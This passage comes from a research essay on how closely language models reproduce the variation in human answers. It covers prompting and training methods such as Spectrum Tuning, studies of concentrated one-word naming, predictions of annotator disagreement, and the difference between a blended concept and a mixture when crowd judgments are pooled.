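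Russo and colleagues developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling to widen both. They counted how often people mentioned each value in dilemmas on a given topic, such as family or work. For each answer, they drew a few values at random according to these frequencies and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. The average error fell from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08, and the share of the top ten values fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent. Because each verdict comes with its own set of values, this method resembles a population of people with different priorities more than a single model with added randomness does.

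The size of the improvement needs an independent check. On the most divided dilemmas, the reported error fell from 0.31 to 0.05. That is lower than expected, because with about 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would be off by about 0.07 on these dilemmas by chance. The value frequencies also came from explanations in the same dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on another forum or with a different public.

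### Training for spread

Another option besides prompting is to train the model on data that contains human variation. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54 overall on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for the pretrained model it started from and 16.56 for the usual post-trained version. Hu and colleagues report that Centaur kept the pretrained model's ability to match divided answers.

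*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this idea. It uses more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, including people's survey answers, ratings of texts, poems and random numbers. Each training example begins with a description of a source, such as a particular respondent, followed by several of that source's outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs, not the description or the questions.

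Predicting a source's outputs in sequence trains a model for two targets. The first prediction trains for the distributional target. The model has little information besides the description, so its log loss is lowest if its probabilities match the spread of all outputs that fit. Later predictions train for the individual target because the model can use earlier outputs, such as the first nine when predicting the tenth, to infer what this particular source is like.

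Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and on seven datasets kept out of training. They used next-word probabilities for every model, so unlike SimBench, they compared pretrained and post-trained models using the same method. The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergences from people's answers for one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the number game, people see a few numbers and judge whether another number belongs with them.

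| Dataset | Pretrained | Usual post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| International opinion surveys | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Interest in books | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Number game | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.051 |

Across all 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning was better than pretraining alone in 10, about equal in 10 and worse in one. Ordinary post-training was worse than pretraining alone in 20 of the 21, the exception being a Llama model predicting random draws from an urn. Most of the benefit of Spectrum Tuning therefore comes from avoiding the damage of ordinary post-training, and the gain over a pretrained model is modest. Spectrum Tuning also has a practical advantage when models have no examples to follow, since spectrum-tuned models then put over 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for pretrained models.

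The usual post-training also made models worse at matching individuals. Sorensen and colleagues gave models some of a source's earlier outputs and asked them to predict the next. In 76 comparisons on their multiple-choice and simple numerical tasks, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate than the pretrained one in 35 and more accurate in 7. Showing a narrow assistant a user's past answers may therefore do less to make up for its narrowness, because post-training seems to weaken its use of them.

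The damage may be reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already gone through ordinary post-training, the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same value they got when starting from pretrained models. This result and the gap between GPT-4's stated percentages and its next-word probabilities suggest that post-training mostly changes how models express what they have learned about people's answers, rather than erasing it.

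Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did about as well as pretrained models on general tests, but usually worse than ordinary post-trained ones. They also often ignored specific requests, such as to answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best reply and matching a spread of replies conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

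Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small post-trained model from 2024, directly on the distribution of human answers, using the shares of OpinionQA respondents who chose each answer as soft labels. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on questions held out of training, compared with 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset.

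A good part of that improvement may come from correcting overconfidence. Jo found that using a single temperature for all questions, with no other training, reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Meister and colleagues also noticed that OpinionQA contains near-duplicate questions, so a random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set.

Jo's second experiment avoids most of this overlap by training on one topic and testing on others, with additional questions from the same polls. Results improved for nearly every pairing. One of the largest gains came from training on politics and testing on trust in institutions, which fits the idea that the model learned something about how people's views are connected. But the gains were measured against the original, overconfident model, and almost any training on divided opinions should teach it to spread its answers more.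 A comparison with the temperature-scaled model would show how much of the gain is specific to the topics.

The same approach recovered the spread less well when people could answer in their own words and the model had to come up with the options itself. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which come with the answers of 100 respondents. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Training reduced the average total variation distance on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions on which the model produced none of the respondents' answers fell from about 30 percent to 20 percent.

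Both kinds of training had side effects. The model trained on OpinionQA became less accurate on a test of general knowledge, while the one trained on *Family Feud* became more accurate. The *Family Feud* model also cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" Jo thinks its replies are shorter because it was trained on brief answers with an end marker. If so, training on longer answers might avoid the problem, but Jo's experiments don't test this.

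## How closely models match the spread in naming, similarity and labelling

People's answers to opinion surveys depend on their values as well as their concepts. Tasks such as naming a vegetable, judging whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, or labelling a comment as hateful show more directly how people use words. Language models' answers usually vary less than people's on these tasks too, and when they vary, the variation often has a different structure from people's.

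### Naming an example

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Nearly every model answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations. The models range from GPT-3.5 to recent releases such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

For trees, 95 percent of the answers were "oak", although hundreds of others would have been correct. For vegetables, 92 percent were "carrot". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. Answers varied more in other categories. The most common virtue, "honesty", made up only 23 percent. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". The instruction to answer in one word doesn't explain the lack of variety, because "oak" led about as often when Parikh left that instruction out.

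Parikh compared the models with people using norms from around 2004, in which American undergraduates listed as many members of a category as they could. Parikh counted only each person's first answer. Across the 20 categories that both studies cover, the most common answer made up 69 percent of model answers on average, compared with 36 percent of people's. Model answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories, the exceptions being occupations and countries.

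| Category | Answer | People's first answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit | orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation | doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

For trees, the total variation distance between models and people is at least 0.64 (0.95 − 0.31), no matter how the remaining answers are split. The result for countries is a special case, because most of the students named their own country and a model doesn't have one.

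The spread of model answers also depends on the prompt's wording. "Diamond" made up 30 percent of answers when the prompt asked for "a gemstone", but 88 percent when it asked for "a precious stone", the phrase used in the human norms. Parikh therefore retested 44 of the models on the six categories where the prompt's wording had differed from the norms, this time using the norms' wording.

These figures pool eight answers from each model but only one from each person. In 14 categories with a complete human distribution, Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer. The top answer then made up 75 percent of the models' answers, compared with 34 percent of people's. Models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories.

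So a model's answers can be narrow without being the human majority's answers. If training had taught the models what share of people give each answer and then only exaggerated the differences, as lowering the temperature does, all 14 top answers would match people's, because the same answer would still rank first. But some of the mismatches may come from the norms. When only a third of people give the top answer, a survey of older people, or of students today, could easily have a different top answer.

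Naming an example is also a different task from judging membership. A model could name a carrot every time and still call a tomato a vegetable 60 percent of the time when asked directly, which would match the imagined survey exactly. The census measures which members of a category models name first, which probably depends more on typicality than on where the category ends. Parikh notes that models may be right to leave out tomatoes, since they are botanically fruit. But oranges are almost as rare in the models' answers, and nobody disputes that they are fruit.

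### Why a panel of models isn't a sample of people

The 105 models are not independent respondents. Sixteen belong to the GPT family, for example, and models from the same family give the same rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants gets something close to three samples from the same distribution.

The models that do stand out differ from the rest in two ways. Parikh scores each model by its surprisal, the average over its answers of

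−log₂(share of the other models' answers that are the same)

with a small adjustment so that an answer nobody else gave doesn't score infinity. An answer that half of the others give scores 1 bit, and an answer that a quarter of them give scores 2. The averages ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76, partly because it answered gouda for cheese and mango for fruit in all eight runs. Such stable differences resemble between-person variation. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 3.23, mainly because its answers were scattered, which is more like within-person variation. It gave the same answer eight times in only 7 of the 96 categories, and its score fell to 2.03 when Parikh set the temperature to 0. Reproducing the divided tomato population, where nobody wavers, would take many models like Claude Fable 5 with different defaults. Running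 one model like DeepSeek v3.2 many times produces the wavering population instead.

Parikh also tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The biggest change came from supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the panel's top answer rose from 23 percent after pretraining to 54 percent after fine-tuning. After two later stages, which train on preferences and rewards, it was 57 percent. Rewarding the model for preferred answers therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of its narrow naming, although in theory such rewards can turn a 60–40 split into 99–1.

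Part of the jump comes from learning to answer at all, since a pretrained model only continues text. To avoid this problem, Parikh compared the probabilities the pretrained models gave about six common answers in each category. The panel's top answer already ranked first in 56 to 68 percent of the categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. So these models seem to have learned most of their top answers in pretraining, and fine-tuning made them give those answers more consistently.

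"Serendipity" doesn't fit this account. The pretrained OLMo model never gave it in 199 answers to "Pick a word", but after fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14 percent. The fine-tuning data includes examples in which a simulated tool returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. Parikh treats this as only a clue to the cause, because nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

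### Answers that vary without forming groups

Murthy and colleagues tested whether a model's simulated people differ from one another as real people do. They used five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training, which rewards answers that people or another AI system prefer, though in most pairs developers had trained the other on example instructions.

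Each simulated subject was a model with a different text placed before the question. The text was either a persona with a race, gender, age, home town and job, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or a Wikipedia sentence with its words scrambled. In other runs, the researchers only raised the temperature, without adding text.

One task asked for the color that each of 199 words brings to mind. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen from 88 colors and later chosen again for the same words. The models gave a color code twice. Murthy and colleagues compared the distance between a subject's own two colors with the average distance between different subjects' colors. If everybody has the same loose association, the two should be equal on average. If people have lasting differences, each person's two colors should be closer together. The score for a word is

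d = average over subjects of |own distance − distance between subjects| / √2

People scored 15.82 on average, and every model scored lower. Preference training reduced the score further for most models. This comparison covers fewer than five pairs because two of the models without preference training gave too many invalid color codes to include.

As printed, the formula doesn't fully separate wavering from disagreement. Suppose red and green are a distance D apart. If half of the subjects always choose red and half always choose green, everyone's own distance is 0 and the distance between subjects averages D/2. If every subject instead picks red or green at random each time, half of them have an own distance of 0 and half have D, while the distance between subjects still averages D/2. In both cases, each subject's own distance differs from the average between subjects by D/2, so the two populations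 get the same score.

A low score is still informative, because it occurs only when the two distances are close for most subjects. In the paper's plots, the models' two distances are also nearly equal on average, while people's own distances are smaller. But differences in wavering could explain some of the human score and some of the drop after preference training.

For the second task, Murthy and colleagues repeated the similarity experiment by Marti and colleagues with up to 1,800 simulated subjects and ran the same kind of clustering on their choices. The clustering groups subjects by all their choices together, so it tests something close to a joint match. For most models, the clustering gave a low probability that the subjects had more than one concept of a word. Preference training lowered this probability by 0.08 on average.

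According to the paper's abstract, no model reached human-like diversity, but its results section reports that a few models without preference training reached the human level on this task. The human level is also doubtful. Murthy and colleagues, citing the original study, give the probability of more than one concept as 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. But Marti and colleagues found that the probability of a single concept was near zero for every word, so both figures should be close to 1.

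The two numbers would fit another quantity from the original study, the chance that two random people have different concepts, which was between 0.30 and 0.86 for the animals and between 0.67 and 0.87 for the politicians. This explanation is only a guess. If it's right, and the paper describes the models' scores correctly, the models that "reached" the human level were compared with a human figure for a different measure, and are further from people than they appear. This wouldn't change the effect of preference training, which doesn't depend on the human figures.

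The simulated subjects agreed with each other about as often as people did, or less often, but the clustering rarely found groups among them. This would happen if all the subjects were drawing from roughly the same probabilities, as in the wavering population. Unrelated and scrambled sentences increased the diversity scores more than personas did. A scrambled Wikipedia sentence gives a model no reason to see penguins as another person would, so a higher diversity score doesn't by itself show that a model has come closer to a human population.

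These models are small and old, but papers from 2026 report related problems. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a language model and human participants rated ability for sentences with "only" or "even". The model gave the highest rating on every trial with "only", and its ratings hardly changed when the researchers sampled it repeatedly at a temperature of 1. The paper argues that repeated runs show noise around one fixed judgment, while human ratings differ because people interpret the sentences differently.

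*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) measured how much of a six-point scale people and models used when rating emotions. Americans' ratings were as spread out as if they had used 4.94 points equally often, compared with an average of 2.79 for models simulating Americans. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that personas often gave very similar answers for demographic groups that differ a lot.

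Personas can still add variety in newer models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they made GPT-5.6 Sol's ideas more diverse. But generating more varied ideas is different from classifying things in consistently different ways.

### Predicting where people disagree

A model whose answers vary little might still predict which items divide people. Testing this requires several human labels per item, preferably many. Most labelled datasets have only a few, but two early collections have many: the CIFAR-10H photographs and ChaosNLI, whose sentence pairs have 100 labels each.

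Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, used five such datasets, covering hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared reasoning models with ordinary post-trained models built on the same pretrained models. Developers train reasoning models with rewards on problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The ordinary models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The researchers tested these three options at five model sizes, with and without examples in the prompt, and with two ways of getting a distribution, for 60 setups in total.

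For each dataset, Ni and colleagues made one set of randomly chosen items and another of divided items, where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The table shows the average total variation distance from the annotators' labels on the divided items. The models saw no examples and gave their answers as percentages, and the figures are averaged over all five model sizes.

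| Dataset | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotions | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotions | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

On all five datasets, the reasoning models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step. On four, they did better than ordinary models that answered directly. When the prompt included examples, they also did worse than the direct-answering models on four of the five. Ni and colleagues report that reasoning models came closer to people in only 18 percent of all matched comparisons on divided items.

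On randomly chosen items, where people agreed more, the reasoning models came closer 62 percent of the time. This resembles the SimBench result that post-training helps where people agree and hurts where they are divided. The paper's abstract says that training on checkable answers degrades predictions of disagreement, which is too broad if it includes the random items. Step-by-step reasoning improved the ordinary models, so the problem may be this training rather than reasoning itself.

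In a sample of 40 items where two related models gave different predictions, the reasoning model mostly relied on the labelling guidelines, as if all annotators would apply them the same way. The ordinary model gave more weight to differences in the annotators' backgrounds. Forcing reasoning models to reason for longer rarely helped.

All the averages in the table are poor in absolute terms. The minority's share on a divided item is between a third and a half, so a program that always predicted a 50–50 split would never be off by more than 0.167 on these items. That program would do badly on ordinary items, though, and unlike the models, it would not have had to identify which items were divided.

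Ni and colleagues' choice of items also makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Suppose 80 percent of the public would call a comment hateful. Five random annotators would still split 3–2, one way or the other, about a quarter of the time, and the comment would then qualify as divided. A model that correctly predicted 80 percent would be compared with the annotators' 60 or 40 percent, an error of at least 0.2. Requiring two dissenters removes some careless answers but not this effect.

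Small classifiers trained on thousands of human labels often beat the language models. ModernBERT, for example, had a distance of only 0.094 on divided chatbot preferences. But it may not have learned which replies divide people. On the random items from the same dataset, its predicted disagreement had a correlation of only 0.003 with the annotators' actual disagreement, as we would expect if it predicted a nearly even split every time.

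Ni and colleagues also found that predicting the majority label and predicting the spread can require different methods. On divided items, asking a model to state percentages came closer to the share of people who chose each label than sampling its answers repeatedly did in 98 percent of comparisons, but sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label. Larger models improved more reliably at predicting the majority than at predicting the shares on divided items.

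Reasoning also makes models' own answers more conventional. In the One-Word Census, the 25 models that allowed users to turn reasoning off had an average surprisal of 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 with it. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore help a model estimate how other people would answer while making its own answers less varied.

### One respondent or a whole population

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, treated each model first as a single person and then as a population. They used 4,407 statements, such as "A cat doesn't want to get wet" and "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Each of 2,046 people saw 50 randomly chosen statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. On average, about 23 people rated each statement. The researchers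 asked 35 models the same two questions and recorded the probabilities each gave to "yes" and "no".

In the first test, a model's answer is the more probable of the two options. Its consensus score is how often it agrees with the human majority, and its awareness score is how often it correctly predicts that majority. The overall score is the square root of their product. For instance, 12 of 21 people agreed that eighty percent of success is showing up. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, which lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score.

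On this test, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. If post-training simply made models answer as the majority does, they should have beaten most people. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5 percent of people, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. People had a small advantage because their own answers counted toward the majority, but a scoring method that addresses this gave similar results. Many of these models are now old, and the overall score rose by 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

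In the second test, Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of "yes" as the share of a simulated population that would say yes. They scored each statement on consensus, meaning how close the population is to unanimity, and on how well its members predict the majority. For example, 86 percent of people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", which gives a consensus of 73 percent. This fits the formula |2p − 1|, where p is the share who agree. A statement that 86 percent of people rejected would have the same consensus, so the test measures whether a model identifies divisive statements, not which side it favors.

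The best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with people's. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with 0.60, the correlation between two random halves of their participants. The real gap is probably larger, because each half has only about 11 ratings per statement, so both sets of scores contain considerable sampling error. The models' scores have no sampling error of this kind, and the researchers compared them with the full group of people. By the standard correction, if halves correlate at 0.60, the full group's scores have a reliability of 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75. A model with exactly the right probabilities would then reach a correlation of about √0.75, or 0.87.

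Newer models weren't always better. The correlation fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes nearly every statement look either unanimous or badly misjudged. Next-word probabilities tend to understate what post-trained models can predict about people, so GPT-4o might have done better if asked for percentages.

The researchers also combined the scores from all 35 models in a regression to predict people's scores. It explained 36 percent of the variation on statements held out of the fit, compared with 17 percent for the best single model. The models' errors must therefore differ to some extent, although the regression needed human ratings to set each model's weight.

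## Averaging many people's concepts into one

A language model whose answers hardly vary but often differ from the majority's might have learned something like an average of many people's concepts. Suppose half of a population switches from "cup" to "bowl" when a container's width reaches 1.2 times its height, and the other half switches at 1.8 times. The average boundary is 1.5, which no one in the population uses.

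I made up these numbers, but the linguist William Labov studied the same pair of words in 1973. Marti and colleagues cite his finding that people can draw the boundary between cups and bowls at different heights and widths.

A model that switches at 1.5 has a blended concept, made by averaging several people's concepts. A mixture would keep both boundaries and give each a weight of one half. The difference shows up when the same person or model classifies two containers:

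| | Width 1.3 times height | Width 1.7 times height |
|---|---|---|
| People who switch at 1.2 | bowl | bowl |
| People who switch at 1.8 | cup | cup |
| Blend, switching at 1.5 | cup | bowl |
| Mixture, half the time | bowl | bowl |
| Mixture, the other half | cup | cup |

Everyone in the population puts these two containers in the same category, and the blend separates them.

The majority is tied on both containers. If 51 of 100 people switched at 1.2, the majority would call both of them bowls, and its concept would be exactly that of the 51. The blend's boundary would only move from 1.5 to 1.494. When people differ only in where they draw the line, the majority's boundary is the median and the blend's is the mean. (When they differ in more than that, the majority pattern can be nobody's too.)

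### Group curves and single people

The share of people who say "bowl" is 0 percent below a ratio of 1.2, 50 percent between 1.2 and 1.8, and 100 percent above that. Each person switches directly from "cup" to "bowl", so the 50 percent step appears only when their answers are pooled. A researcher who read the pooled curve as one person's judgments would wrongly conclude that people can't decide about containers with ratios between 1.2 and 1.8.

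When there are many different boundaries, the steps merge into a smooth curve. Égré (2026) illustrates this with "tall" in *Vagueness*. If the height at which "tall" starts to apply is normally distributed with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, about 16 percent of judgments will count a 175 cm man as tall, and 84 percent will count a 185 cm man as tall. Like a 60–40 split, this curve could come from lasting differences between people or from individuals wavering, but Égré gives some reason to expect lasting differences. For example, a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old apply "old" differently, and people's own height partly influences whom they call tall.

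*A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language* (Hersh and Caramazza, 1976) describes the proposal that a word's boundary is a region in which the word gradually stops applying. A smooth group curve can't establish that this is true of any single speaker, though it seems to support the proposal. McCloskey and Glucksberg's finding that students often changed their own answers about intermediate items is better evidence that individual boundaries are blurred too.

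Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1956, when William Estes warned that the shape of an individual's learning curve can't be inferred from the group's. If each person masters a task suddenly but at a different moment, the group's average score still rises gradually. In 1963, Tucker and Messick studied similarity judgments using multidimensional scaling, which maps items so that those judged more different are farther apart. They found several distinct and consistent viewpoints and, as Marti and colleagues recount, objected that the "average person" of other studies may not resemble any participant.

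Ashby, Maddox and Lee showed in 1994 that averaging can also make a theory look better than it is. A standard scaling model may fit averaged similarity ratings very well even if it fits no single person's ratings. Averaging can change the structure of the data. For example, if one person finds penguins very like whales and unlike chickens, and another finds the reverse, their average puts penguins halfway between whales and chickens, an orderly arrangement that matches neither person's judgments.

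### Why the average scores well

Suppose each person's concept is a point x, meaning a list of numbers such as boundaries or similarity ratings. Let m be the average of all these points, and let V be the average squared distance from a person to m. For two people x and y, picked at random and independently, the expected squared distance is

E|x − y|² = E|x − m|² + E|y − m|² − 2E[(x − m)·(y − m)] = V + V − 0 = 2V

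The last term is zero because the two people's deviations from the average are independent. So the average squared distance between two people is 2V, while the average squared distance from a person to the blend is only V. In the cup example, everyone is 0.3 from the average boundary, so V is 0.09. Two random people have the same boundary half the time and are 0.6 apart the other half, which gives an average squared distance of 0.18.

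The average therefore passes any test that requires a model to be as close to people as they are to each other. A model at distance d from the average also passes if d² is no more than V, because its expected squared distance from a random person is V + d². Any boundary between 1.2 and 1.8 would pass.

The factor of two depends on squaring the distances. With unsquared distances, the blend and a random person are both 0.3 from people on average in the cup example. But the blend is never farther from people on average than a random person is, because averaging over y before taking the distance can't increase it.

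Averaging a few people's concepts gives most of this advantage. The average of k random people has an expected squared distance of V + V/k from somebody else, which is 1.2V for five people and about 1.03V for 29.

All of this can hold even if nobody is near the blend. Suppose people vary independently, to the same degree and along a normal curve, on each of n numbers, and call a person close to the blend if their squared distance from it is less than half of V. Then 52 percent of people are close when n is 1, 11 percent when n is 10, and fewer than one in 100,000 when n is 100. Real judgments are correlated, which makes the effective number of dimensions smaller. If people differ only in where they put a cut-off, there is just one dimension, and the blend will often be close to somebody's concept, unless people fall into two camps, as in the cup example.

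Averaging, like voting, removes slips, but whether this justifies the blend depends on how large a person's slips are compared with the lasting differences between people. The participants of Marti and colleagues contradicted themselves on 12 percent of choices. If the two options count as 0 and 1, the average squared distance between a person's first and second answers is 0.12. If a blend gives each option the share of people who chose it, its average squared distance from a person's answer is half that between two people's answers. The paper reports that two people disagree 50 percent of the time, so the blend's distance is 0.25, and a person's own earlier answer is a far better guide. If two people disagreed 30 percent of the time, the blend's distance would be 0.15, and it would be almost as good a guide as asking the same person again.

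### Similarity judgments from a pooled crowd

Many comparisons between people and AI systems use a single set of similarity judgments from a large crowd. One of the largest is the THINGS odd-one-out dataset, with 4.7 million responses about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a participant saw three photographs and chose the one that belonged least with the others. One person could judge only a tiny fraction of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so researchers normally combine everyone's answers.

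Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million of these judgments. Each model represents a photograph as a vector. For each model, they learned one matrix for all participants. The matrix reweights and mixes the numbers in the model's vectors so that the two most similar photographs in a triplet would tend to be the two that participants kept together.

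The fitted models also give probabilities, which Avitan and Golan adjusted so that simulated answers would vary as much as human ones. This is sensible for their purpose, but it turns any lasting difference between participants into randomness in one simulated respondent.

To find out how much variation to aim for, they used 1,000 triplets that 30 people had all judged. Each person's answer matched the majority of the other 29 people 67.8 percent of the time. They call this figure the noise ceiling, and several fitted models came close to it. But two participants would probably match each other less often. If the majority answer got 67.8 percent of the votes on every triplet and the other votes split evenly, two participants would match only 51 percent of the time. A model at the ceiling therefore predicts a person's answers about as well as the majority of 29 people does, which is better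 than one person predicts another's.

Some of the 32.2 percent may be predictable disagreement rather than noise. If some participants consistently sort things by use and others by appearance, a model given information about who is answering could exceed the ceiling.

Avitan and Golan's main concern was whether a good fit identifies the right model. They used one fitted model to generate artificial answers, refitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the model that had generated the answers predicted them best. With a few thousand triplets, it did so less than 20 percent of the time, and even with 4.2 million the rate stayed below 80 percent. Random guessing would get 5 percent, so fitting had made the models harder to tell apart, but not indistinguishable.

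Fitting moved all 20 models' representations toward those of VICE, a separate model made directly from the human judgments. The models that moved furthest tended to be the hardest to identify as the source of the artificial answers. So some of a fitted model's resemblance to the crowd comes from the fitting. But models predicted people less well without fitting, and Avitan and Golan describe a trade-off between accurate prediction and telling models apart.

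Even a comparison that doesn't fit the model to human judgments can combine many people's judgments into one. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a study by Du and colleagues that collected odd-one-out judgments from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The researchers derived a space of 66 dimensions from each set of judgments, and the two AI systems' spaces aligned strongly with the human one. Because there was only one human space, this result shows that both systems resembled the pooled judgments, but not how closely they resembled any individual participant.

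Researchers also train models on pooled judgments. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* that models of human similarity normally represent population averages. They cite Muttenthaler and colleagues, who extended a limited number of pooled judgments to many more images and used the result to train large vision models. Other systems built on those models may inherit these averaged judgments.

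### Probes trained on pooled labels

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, to look for a concept inside the model. To look for "sport", they would collect the vectors for many activities, label each activity as a sport or not, and train the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the model's vector space, which researchers may call the model's sport direction.

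If several people labelled the same activities and the researchers averaged their labels, the probe learns a blend. For a probe fitted by least squares this is exact. Let H be the table of vectors, with one row per activity, and y the list of labels. The best weights are

w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy

This formula is linear in the labels, so averaging the labels of n people gives the average of the weights that n separate probes would have had, provided there are enough activities to determine the weights. Other common probes also produce a compromise, but it is generally not an exact average of the separate weights.

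Suppose one group thinks of sports as strenuous, another thinks of them as governed by rules, and the model has a separate direction for each idea. If the two directions are at right angles and equally strong, a probe trained on both groups' pooled labels points 45 degrees away from each. A researcher could report this direction as the model's concept of sport, even though it came from averaging the labels.

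The pooled probe could score highly despite this problem. The groups that Verheyen and Storms found within a category ranked its items similarly, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.91. If two equally variable sets of scores correlate at r, their average correlates with each at √((1 + r)/2). Even when r is 0.73, that correlation is 0.93, so a probe that matched the average would score very well against both groups' judgments.

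The researcher also partly chooses where the probe draws its boundary. Égré points out that a classifier's decisions depend on a probability threshold, which people set partly according to how harmful different errors would be. A probe flexible enough to reproduce the pooled cup data exactly would put its boundary at 1.2 with a threshold of 40 percent for "bowl", and at 1.8 with a threshold of 60 percent. In this case the pooled shares still contain both boundaries, but a probe that can only draw one smooth curve would lose them.

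Training a separate probe for each annotator avoids averaging their concepts together, but two probes can also differ because each had few labels to learn from. To check for this, researchers could split each annotator's labels in half and train a probe on each half. If probes for different annotators differ more than the two probes for one annotator do, the annotators probably differ consistently. Even then, the model may not use the directions these probes find, since a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the model's answers.

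### Models of one person

Models that predict individual annotators' labels usually share most of their weights across annotators and learn a few extra weights for each person. The shared weights capture what people have in common using everyone's labels, so the model needs each person's own labels only to learn how that person differs. The LeWiDi competition's task of predicting a specific annotator's label called for roughly this kind of model.

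Chong and colleagues did something similar for similarity judgments. Eight people each spent 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones close together. The researchers started from DreamSim, a model already fitted to pooled human judgments, which represents each image as 1,792 numbers. For each person, they learned a weight for each number, so that some numbers counted more and others less. A penalty kept the weights near 1, so each personal model started as DreamSim and moved away from it only where that person's judgments supported a change.

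On held-out photographs, DreamSim's similarities correlated with each person's own judgments at 0.245 on average, and the personal versions' at 0.314. The personal version was better for all eight people. Both correlations are low, but the highest achievable correlation depends on how consistently each person would arrange the same photographs a second time.

Chong and colleagues then adjusted another set of models, each trained on one person's brain scans to predict that person's brain responses to images. In one version they moved each model's similarities closer to DreamSim's, and in another closer to those of the personal model. They also tested whether people with similar judgments had similar models.

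| Brain model | Correlation with the person's own judgments | Correlation with who resembles whom |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.192 | −0.03 |
| Adjusted toward pooled similarity | 0.287 | −0.10 |
| Adjusted toward personal similarity | 0.377 | 0.51 |

The middle row is what we would expect from the derivation above, since moving a model toward the average brings it closer to people in general but adds no information about how they differ. Only the personal version captured those differences. The figures in the last column are rough because eight people make only 28 pairs.

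The blend is still a reasonable first guess when a model has no information about a person, because no other single guess has a lower expected squared error. But it can be a poor guess to keep. In the cup example, the blend is wrong for everyone, and asking a person about one container with a ratio of 1.5 would reveal which boundary they have.

A model could keep a concept for each group, as a middle option between one for everybody and one for each person. This still averages within the groups. V is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them. The within-group variance is a person's expected squared distance from their own group's average. It is zero for the cups, but it wasn't among the Leuven students, because students in the same sports group had different cut-offs. Marti and colleagues' clusters are tight enough that averaging within one should lose little besides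 slips.

### Blend or mixture inside a language model

One reply is that language models don't average anything. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes "the average of the internet" in its list. Pretraining teaches a model a whole distribution, including rare patterns, rather than a single average answer. Lin attributes bland, consensus-style output mostly to developers' later choices, such as low temperatures, post-training that favors generic phrasing, and the same instructions for every user. He recommends varying the prompt and the sampling settings before concluding that a model can only produce the average.

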